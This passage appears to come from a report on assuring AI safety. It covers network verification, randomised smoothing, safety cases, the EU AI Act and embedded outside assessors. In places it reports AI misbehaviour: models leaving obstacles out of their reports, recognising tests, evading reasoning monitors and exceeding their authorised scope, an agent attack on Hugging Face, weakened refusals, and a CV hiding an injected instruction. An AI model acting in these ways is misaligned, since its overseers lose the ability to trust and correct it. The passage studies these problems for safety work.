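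With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the team's solver, avoids checking most of them. It splits on a unit, considering its two states separately, only after repeatedly trying to satisfy the equations without doing so. It also keeps calculating limits on each unit's value, which often rule out one of the two states. The team often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the limits determined the states of all the others.

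The table shows seven of the ten properties they checked. Reluplex proved the other three, each for one network.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
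| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| With an intruder close by and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

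The refutation in the last row identified an input for which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace. This was a real fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In the 35 refutations, the stated property was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the team later decided that this was acceptable.

None of the ten properties is a guarantee that the aircraft won't collide. To prove that, engineers would also have to describe how both aircraft move after the system gives its advice, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

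### Randomised smoothing

Exact methods of this kind soon became too slow as networks grew. Randomised smoothing works with a classifier of any size, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how strong that guarantee is.

Suppose an X-ray program labels each scan "urgent" or "routine". The hospital makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the program on all of them and uses the most common label. A small change to the original scan can shift the vote only slightly. The winning label therefore stays the same for every altered scan within a distance R of the original:

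R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, or a lower limit on it.
- pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up label, or an upper limit on it.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28.

To measure the distance between two scans, one squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

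Let σ be 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The hospital tries 100,000 noisy copies, and the program labels 90,300 of them "urgent". The hospital can then be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.9, so pB is at most 0.1. This gives R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If an attacker changed 100 pixels by 0.06 each, a total distance of 0.6, the label would still be "urgent".

The proof uses the worst classifier that fits the observed votes. If someone moves the scan by a distance d, that classifier's share of "urgent" votes falls from 90% to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The share reaches 50% when d is 0.64, and beyond that distance "routine" could get more votes.

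Cohen and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With a noise level of 0.25, the classifier labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 49% were both labelled correctly and certified to a radius of 0.5. Certifying a radius of 3 required more noise, which made the pictures harder to recognise, and only 12% met both conditions. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

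The 99.9% refers only to the sampling of noise, so the guarantee for a particular scan, unlike a failure rate from testing, doesn't depend on whether other scans resemble it. But the guarantee is only that the label won't change. If the program labels a collapsed lung "routine" in nearly every noisy copy, the wrong label gets a large certified radius.

### What verifiers can handle now

Solvers have become much faster since 2017, when Reluplex needed 50 hours to prove one property of one ACAS Xu network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu questions within the 116 seconds allowed for each. The table gives some results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines fast calculation of limits with splitting.

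| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is suitable throughout a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Altering between one and all of the pixels doesn't change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
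| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range doesn't change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The tool settled every question about VGG-16 but failed on many about the competition's transformers, which had only two or three layers and less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain more complicated operations than the units in ACAS Xu.

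The traffic-sign results show that verification can be useful even without a proof. Two of the three classifiers recognised more than 95% of ordinary German signs, yet the tool found harmful alterations in 36 of the 45 cases and proved none of the 45 safe.

Most of these properties concern small changes to an input, partly because such changes are easy to specify. *Science of Safe AI* notes that real disturbances to a camera image come from rain, fog or people altering the scene, and that verifiers often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. No one has a formula for "there is a pedestrian in this picture", so engineers can't yet state mathematically, let alone prove, that a car will stop for every pedestrian.

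The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an answer near the boundary can be wrong. The organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Safety is much harder to prove for language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. A verifier that can only run the model would have to try them all in the worst case, so a practical proof has to cover a set of texts whose structure it can use. Other researchers analyze the model's internal workings. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified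 limits for single attention layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but these limits reveal little about what the whole model will write.

Some safety claims cannot be proved because they are false. AISI's testers got past every system's safeguards, so the claim "this chatbot never helps anyone build a weapon" was false for those systems.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building systems around a proof from the start. Their approach has three components:

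- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee has to be quantitative, but it need not be absolute. It can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

A simplified version of the hospital's heparin assistant, with invented numbers, shows how the components work together. In the world model, a patient's body clears between 30% and 60% of the drug between doses. The specification requires the level just after each dose to stay between 50 and 100 units. In this example, the assistant always gives 30 units. A patient at 100 who clears 30% falls to 70, and the next dose brings the level back to 100. A patient at 50 who clears 60% falls to 20 and returns to 50. These are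 the extreme cases, so anyone who starts within the limits stays within them, however long the treatment lasts. If the assistant were a neural network that chose each dose, the verifier would also have to prove something about its choices.

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that describing the world and deciding what counts as safe are harder than the proof. In the heparin example the proof is easy, but the model and the specification can be wrong. A patient with a failing liver might clear only 20% of the heparin between doses, so a level of 100 would rise to 110 after the next dose and keep climbing towards 150. The model also leaves out typing errors, such as a nurse entering 21 instead of 12. If the specification set only an upper limit, an assistant that gave no heparin at all would satisfy it.

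Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model only has to cover the effects that matter for the specification, and that how much detail is enough depends on the use. Where the modellers are uncertain, they can overestimate the range of possible effects or use several models at once. The hospital could assume that some patients clear only 10% of the drug and look for a dosing rule that is safe for them too.

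This is a good answer for a drug pump or a collision-avoidance system, where physics and physiology limit what can happen. It is less convincing for a general-purpose chatbot, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers. A cautious model of those people would have to include possible misuse of almost any answer, so only a chatbot that never replied would pass, while a less cautious model might omit the misuse that matters.

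### When AI writes the proofs

AI systems now write large proofs that a computer can check line by line, so people don't have to trust the system that wrote them. AI is also making verifiers faster to build. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to write the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It came a close second in the 2026 competition, and Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers from it.

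Ordinary software is likely to benefit first. In *ConVer* (2026), language models write contracts, which state what each part of a program requires and what it promises in return, so that a checker can deal with one part at a time. The checker reached a result on up to 62% of 24 hard programs, up from 42%. The limiting factor was the quality of the contracts, and the experiment used small models, so stronger ones may do better.

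Easier proofs about ordinary software could make AI systems safer without any proof about the model. For example, a shop could put a small program between its AI agent and its customer database, and prove that the program never passes on a delete command without a person's approval. The proof would hold regardless of the model's size or behavior, but it would not cover any other route to the database.

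AI systems that make proofs easier to find will probably help less with the model itself. A mathematical theorem is usually true for reasons that a proof can set out. A trained network may have a property only because of how billions of numbers happen to combine, and there may be no short proof of that. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of networks like ACAS Xu is NP-complete, which means that few researchers expect any method to be fast in every case.

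A proof checker also can't detect that a specification omits the case of patients who receive too little heparin. Specifications are usually much shorter than proofs, so doctors and engineers can read them and look for omissions. This review matters even more if one AI system writes both the specification and the proof, because the easiest way for it to get a proof accepted is to write a specification that requires too little.

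## How is the evidence turned into a decision to release?

A hospital that has finished testing its heparin assistant may have a hazard analysis, some failure rates, a red team's report and a proof about one piece of software. None of these shows by itself that the assistant is ready for patients. In several dangerous industries, anyone who wants to run a system must combine such evidence into a single argument, called a safety case.

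### How a safety case works

British nuclear operators must write a safety case for any operation that could affect safety, and they derive the plant's operating limits from it. European makers of railway signalling write one under the standard EN 50129 and must include the conditions that the railway has to observe for the argument to hold. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires one for military equipment. Accidents helped to spread the method. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* that the British offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

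A regulator can instead write detailed rules and check that everyone follows them, which works well for familiar technology. Suitable rules may not exist for a new design, so the people who know the design best have to explain why it is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in their explanation.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using a notation that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. They write the main claim at the top and the narrower claims that support it underneath, and explain why the narrower claims are enough. They keep dividing claims until evidence, such as a test report, supports each one directly. They also write down the context and assumptions. The argument is weaker than a mathematical proof because new information can overturn it.

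### A safety case for a shop's chatbot

Suppose an online shop that sells household appliances wants a chatbot to answer its customers. The shop's main claim is that the chatbot is acceptably safe for answering questions about orders and appliances on its website. The shop has decided to tolerate at most one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions about appliances.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
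|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives dangerous advice less than once per 1,000 appliance questions | No dangerous answers to 3,000 questions taken from last year's customer emails | Customers will ask the chatbot what they used to ask by email |
| It can't reveal one customer's details to another | The database releases only the records of the customer who has logged in, and 500 attempts to get round this failed | The person who has logged in is the customer |
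| It can't pay out a large sum by mistake | Separate software blocks refunds above £50 until an employee approves them | Employees check each refund before approving it |

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure support the first claim with 95% confidence. But a reviewer asks what customers do when a cooker starts to smell of burning, and the answer is that they phone. The emails therefore contain almost no emergencies, so the test barely covered the questions where a bad answer is most likely to hurt someone. The chatbot would get those questions, because the shop plans to close its phone line when the chatbot launches.

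The shop then tries the chatbot on questions from 300 recorded calls and gets six dangerous answers, or 2%. If such questions make up a tenth of customers' appliance questions, they alone will produce two dangerous answers per 1,000, twice the limit. The main claim fails, although the original test results were correct and the other two claims are unchallenged.

The shop could keep the phone line and have the chatbot transfer customers who mention smoke, burning or an electric shock. The shop would then be making a new claim that these customers reach a person quickly, and would need evidence that they do so at three in the morning as well as on a weekday afternoon.

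### From physical safety to ethics

Safety cases traditionally deal with physical harm. Porter and colleagues extend the method to ask whether using an AI system is ethically acceptable, by which they mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Their PRAISE template has separate arguments for beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for human autonomy and justice. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others by making the information behind them available.

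Under non-maleficence, the developer has to show that the system causes no *unjustified* harm. Some risk can be justified, for instance because it is small and unlikely or because the people who bear it also benefit. The developer proceeds in four steps:

- list every group that bears a risk;
- identify the hazards for each group, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, discrimination, loss of work and environmental damage;
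- establish the kind, likelihood and severity of each hazard, with empirical evidence for the likelihood;
- show that someone will keep monitoring the hazards for as long as the system is in use.

Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary driverless taxi service. Its risk-bearers include passengers, pedestrians filmed by its cameras, residents, and human taxi drivers who may lose their jobs. Unlike the OECD and the European guidelines, PRAISE also covers discrimination under non-maleficence.

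The developer records the remaining risks in a table and uses it in the argument about justice, along with similar tables of benefits and limits on autonomy. No group may bear risk without any benefit, and a group that gains very little must receive compensation, which for the taxi drivers might be retraining. If the developer can't remove such an imbalance, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that it should not deploy the system. The appliance shop would have trouble here too, because customers who can't use its website would lose the phone line and gain nothing from the chatbot.

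PRAISE makes it much harder to overlook a group of people, but it doesn't resolve how to make the hardest measurements. Porter and colleagues say further research must settle how to measure psychological harm or economic exclusion, and whether either has a tolerable level. They describe the template but don't carry out the analysis for a real system.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), a later proposal from York by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, connects these ethical questions to engineering evidence. It links PRAISE to an argument about the safety of the whole system in its surroundings, links that argument to one about the trained model, and also covers the dangers of the most capable models. For example, an assessor can start from a harm to pedestrians, find the requirement that should prevent it, and trace that requirement to the data and tests for the part that detects pedestrians.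 If that part fails a test, the assessor can trace the links back to see who is now at risk.

### How AI developers argue for release

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments that the developer of a powerful model could make. The simplest is that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If the model is capable enough, the developer can argue that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, or that the model would behave well even when it had the chance to do harm. Developers can no longer make the simplest argument for the strongest models, at least in cybersecurity, because OpenAI has placed several of them at its Critical threshold.

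OpenAI makes its case for release in documents called system cards. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It describes what the models can do, then the threat models, which set out who might cause harm and how, and then the safeguards. The table rearranges the card's main points as a safety case, drawing on the summary and criticism in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

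| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knows which dangerous abilities the models have | Tests put both at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and Astra at High for AI self-improvement | A model that recognises a test could hide what it can do |
| Safeguards prevent misuse | Jailbreak tests, and checks by outside experts | The models' resistance to jailbreaks got worse during development, and OpenAI had to adjust what they refuse |
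| The models rarely misbehave on their own | On most alignment tests they did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra | They were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and Astra showed more signs of recognising tests |
| Monitoring would catch misbehaviour | Tests of monitors that read the model's written reasoning | In some tests, Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading them |

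Outside testing strengthened the claim about misuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests using requests designed to evade screening. Versions with all the safeguards on refused throughout. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, however, an early version of Astra rarely refused, unlike earlier models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. Customers' protection had therefore depended on the filters alone until the update restored a second layer, the model's own refusals. SecureBio got access 22 days before the release and delivered its final report four days before it.

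The weakest claim is that the models rarely misbehave on their own. Testers can check a safeguard by attacking it, but the more often Astra recognises alignment tests, the less its good scores reveal about its behaviour in ordinary use. Monitoring is meant to catch what the tests miss, but it has also become less reliable for Astra. Mowshowitz thinks monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see both the model's reasoning and its actions, but doubts that this will last. Mowshowitz also expects test scores to become more misleading over time, so an unchanged score may hide a decline.

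OpenAI's new monitoring also has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Engineers can write a safety case for a signalling system around the railway that will use it, but OpenAI can't list every use of GPT-6.2, so it concentrates on a few severe threats. This makes the safety argument manageable, but a hospital that builds on the model still needs its own safety case.

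Somebody then has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Seven weeks before it released GPT-6.2, OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked it to do without checking back. Kanchwala adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations,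 one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported what it had done.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that Jain connected the problem to an improvement in the model. It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that doesn't give up at the first obstacle is more useful, but sometimes the obstacle is a restriction it ought to respect.

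This is good evidence that test results can stop a release at a leading company, even shortly before a planned launch. The standard the model failed is less clear. The public knows what the two evaluations covered and that the results were worse than before, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's scores, the scores it needed to pass, or whether anyone set those passing scores before the tests. The capability thresholds in the Preparedness Framework don't settle this, because the problem was the model's behavior, not its capabilities.

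OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a result on one test of this kind for the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra. When faced with a difficult or impossible task, the earlier model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. If OpenAI used the same test for GPT-6.1 Astra, any violation would have made it worse than its predecessor, so "worse" could describe a small decline or a large one.

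OpenAI's standard can't simply be that a new model must never do worse than the last one. It released GPT-6.2 although both versions were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports, a fault that seems closely related to one of GPT-6.1 Astra's. The decline may have been smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's, or OpenAI may have thought that other safeguards made up for it. Without the scores and the limits, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 to the same standard.

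Cancelling a release also leaves some of the risk, because employees often use a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats internal use as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. A complete safety case would therefore have to justify letting staff use the model as well as releasing it.

### What the Nimrod inquiry found

The best-known failure of a safety case involved an RAF Nimrod, a British reconnaissance plane. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. For decades, the duct and the refuelling equipment had been close enough for this to happen.

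Between 2001 and 2005, the plane's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence that rated the risk of fire in that part of the aircraft as tolerable. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that the work was finished. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

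Leveson argued more broadly, in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, a habit known as confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have engineers start with a hazard analysis, early enough to change the design. An AI company is especially prone to this bias when it writes its safety case a few weeks before a launch date, with competitors close behind.

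A well-organized safety case can also make its conclusion look more certain than it is. If the case rests on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. A reader who sees a test report attached to each claim may be far more confident than that. Some researchers therefore propose calculating a level of confidence for the whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined such methods in 2017 and found that they can give implausible results, so the calculated figure may only add to the false confidence.

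### Making the argument easier to attack

The Haddon-Cave inquiry recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having people who know the equipment write them. It also recommended renaming them "risk cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong.

Other reformers build the search for faults into the argument. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University set out in 2015, the people making the argument list reasons to doubt each claim, each piece of evidence and each step between them. They then try to remove the doubts one at a time, and keep any they can't remove in the argument for readers to see. For the shop's chatbot, one doubt would be that customers with emergencies don't send emails. If somebody had written that down, the shop would have had to check its phone records before relying on the 3,000 clean tests. The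 method reduces confirmation bias, but people still have to think of the doubts and be willing to record them.

An independent reviewer has less reason to protect the argument. But Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the defence company that filled this role on the Nimrod project, had supported the safety case without properly checking BAE Systems' work. As well as independence, a reviewer therefore needs time, access to the underlying evidence and an explicit instruction to try to defeat the argument. It also helps if the reviewer can report to someone other than the team that wants to launch.

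Developers can also make their decisions easier to challenge by stating in advance which results would stop a release. If OpenAI had published limits for its tests of scope and honest reporting before it ran those tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, anyone could have checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the limits in November. Some test questions would have to stay secret, but a company could still publish its limits.

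## Who checks a developer's claim that its system is safe?

Even if a developer publishes its limits in advance, outsiders have to trust the test results it compares with those limits, and the developer usually ran the tests itself. Checks on its work range from a questionnaire that only the developer reads to outside experts who work in the company's offices.

### Questionnaires and catalogues

The European expert group's self-assessment questionnaire is called the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Under technical robustness and safety, developers answer questions such as these, slightly reworded:

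- Did you define risks, risk metrics and risk levels for each specific use?
- Could low accuracy lead to critical or damaging consequences?
- Do you have a way to tell when a change to the system calls for a new safety review?

The first question might have helped the shop that planned to close its phone line, because someone listing each use of the chatbot separately could have noticed that one use was handling emergencies. But ALTAI has no pass mark and developers don't have to show anyone else their answers, so a developer can answer "yes" even if its risk levels make no sense.

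Critics also fear that people will tick every box and believe they have done what ethics requires. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, address this with training sessions where small groups use a checklist based on ALTAI to argue about a realistic case, decide which problems are most serious, and justify what they would do about them. In early sessions, participants had trouble matching problems to requirements, partly because some problems fit more than one. For example, worries about automated reporting in health care can come under human oversight or under robustness and safety, depending partly on who is judging. Two careful teams could therefore fill in ALTAI differently for the same X-ray program. Discussion also can't make a reluctant developer look for problems, though it helps people who want to find them.

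Certification catalogues replace such questions with items that someone else can check. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published one in 2021 that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each, the developer first estimates how much damage a failure could do. Unless it rates the potential damage as "little", it then analyses the risks, sets measurable targets, and documents what it has done about the data, the model, the surrounding system and day-to-day operation. Finally, it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. An assessor can examine every step.

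The developer of the X-ray program might define "reliable" as missing at most 5% of collapsed lungs on scans from three hospitals that supplied no training data. An assessor can ask for those scans and repeat the test. But the developer could instead choose a limit of 20%, which would be much easier to meet, and a hospital that sees only the certificate can't tell which limit was used.

Some certificates cover a company's procedures rather than its products. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. A company can be certified under it and still sell a program that misses too many collapsed lungs.

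### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes the safety principle binding for high-risk systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery. The main safety duties are in Articles 9 and 15. The table applies them to a program that ranks job applicants.

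| Duty | What the provider must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance | Decide before testing how far error rates for men and women may differ |
| Accuracy | Reach a level that suits the system's purpose, and state it in the instructions | Tell employers how often the program ranks qualified people too low |
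| Robustness | Make the system cope with errors and faults, and stop it from learning from its own biased results | Don't retrain it on hiring decisions that it influenced, unless someone corrects for this |
| Cybersecurity | Protect it against attacks such as poisoned training data and altered inputs | Stop it from obeying text hidden in a CV that tells it to rank the applicant first |

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra would have been easier to judge if the company had set thresholds before testing, but the duty to do so covers only high-risk systems, not a general-purpose model on its own.

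The system's use determines who checks that the provider has done all this. For recruitment, education, credit scoring and most other uses the Act names, the provider does the check itself, and no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. The provider reviews its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system complies, and attaches the CE mark, which is also found on toys and kettles.

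For biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, the provider may check its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. A notified body can demand the training and test data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. The provider still chooses the body and pays its fees.

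Products that already need outside approval still need it under the AI Act. European law treats the X-ray program as a medical device, and a notified body has to approve most diagnostic software. That body checks the Act's AI requirements in the same review.

Under the Act, a program that could turn away thousands of job applicants gets a weaker check than one that sorts medical scans. According to its preamble, certifiers have experience mainly with product safety, so legislators limited outside checks of other systems "at least in an initial phase". That is a reasonable explanation for the first few years, but the limit also means that the sellers of a biased recruitment program are the people best placed to notice the bias before its release.

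Harmonised standards, meaning those the EU has listed in its Official Journal, matter even where a provider checks its own system. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't say how to measure it for a recruitment program. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, an authority can still challenge the provider but has to show what is wrong. Without a standard, the provider has to work out what the law requires and defend its answer.

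### Why the rules are late

The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

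The main argument for waiting is that companies and authorities were not ready. Pinsent Masons, also a law firm, describes the delay as a way to provide more time for standards, tools and guidelines. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management, which covers how a company should organise its work but not how accurate a recruitment program should be. The news site Forkast reports that in June only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that will oversee the Act. If the rules had started in August, honest companies would have paid for compliance without knowing what counted as enough, and careless companies in many countries would have faced little risk of enforcement.

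Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay did not fix the real problem, which is that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo therefore expects companies to face the same burden in 2027. This is an argument for changing the rules, and it will convince only people who agree that they are excessive.

The people these systems affect have the opposite complaint. Applicants will wait 16 more months for protection that the EU had promised them, and some will wait longer. If a system is already on the market when the rules start, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly or it is meant for public authorities. Other recruitment programs that go on sale before December 2027 can therefore stay exempt as long as their providers don't significantly change the design.

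The case for delay is stronger for duties that depend on standards, because a provider can't show that it followed a standard that doesn't exist. But a provider doesn't need a standard to write down its thresholds before a test or to tell customers how often its program is wrong, so the EU could have kept the original date for duties like those. The new timetable is also tight, because the standard on risk management is due in March 2027, which leaves providers nine months to apply it even if it isn't delayed again.

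### Scoring companies on their promises

The high-risk rules depend on a system's intended use, so they don't fit a general-purpose model that people use for almost anything. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, but no notified body has to approve such a model before release. Outsiders are therefore largely limited to checking whether developers have done what they promised.

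In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed scoring guide for the eight commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House in 2023, then used it to score what 16 companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

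The researchers scored public evidence, so a company with good security could score zero if it preferred not to describe that security to potential thieves. A company that writes a good policy and ignores it could also score well. These results are better evidence of how little the public could verify than of how safely each company behaved.

One way round this is to ask the companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) sent them a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, which grades their safety practices more broadly. OpenAI answered that the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its model o3 before release, and that they had received both early and near-final versions. Independent experts used questionnaire answers and public documents to grade seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C and Google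 DeepMind a C−, and two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, failed. Both exercises are more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of how the companies behave now. The basic limit of both is that the graders had to rely on whatever the companies chose to tell them.

### Assessors inside the company

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before customers see it. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by questioning the model. And a model that recognises a test may hide how it would otherwise behave. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The attack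 happened so early in development that no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo hoped to become an embedded assessor when it wrote this, but its reasons are still good.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside assessors access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo is looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers, METR for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and Transluce for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models during training.

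The table compares the terms. The details about Anthropic come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Those about OpenAI come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

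| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company equipment, a workspace and internal tools | Varies. Apollo has six people for four months; Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can't block a report but can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
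| Delay | METR published its first large assessment a week after finishing the work | OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them |
| Independence | METR took no payment for that assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends |

Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. It will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, a right that Apollo also negotiated. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read the parts that are not made public.

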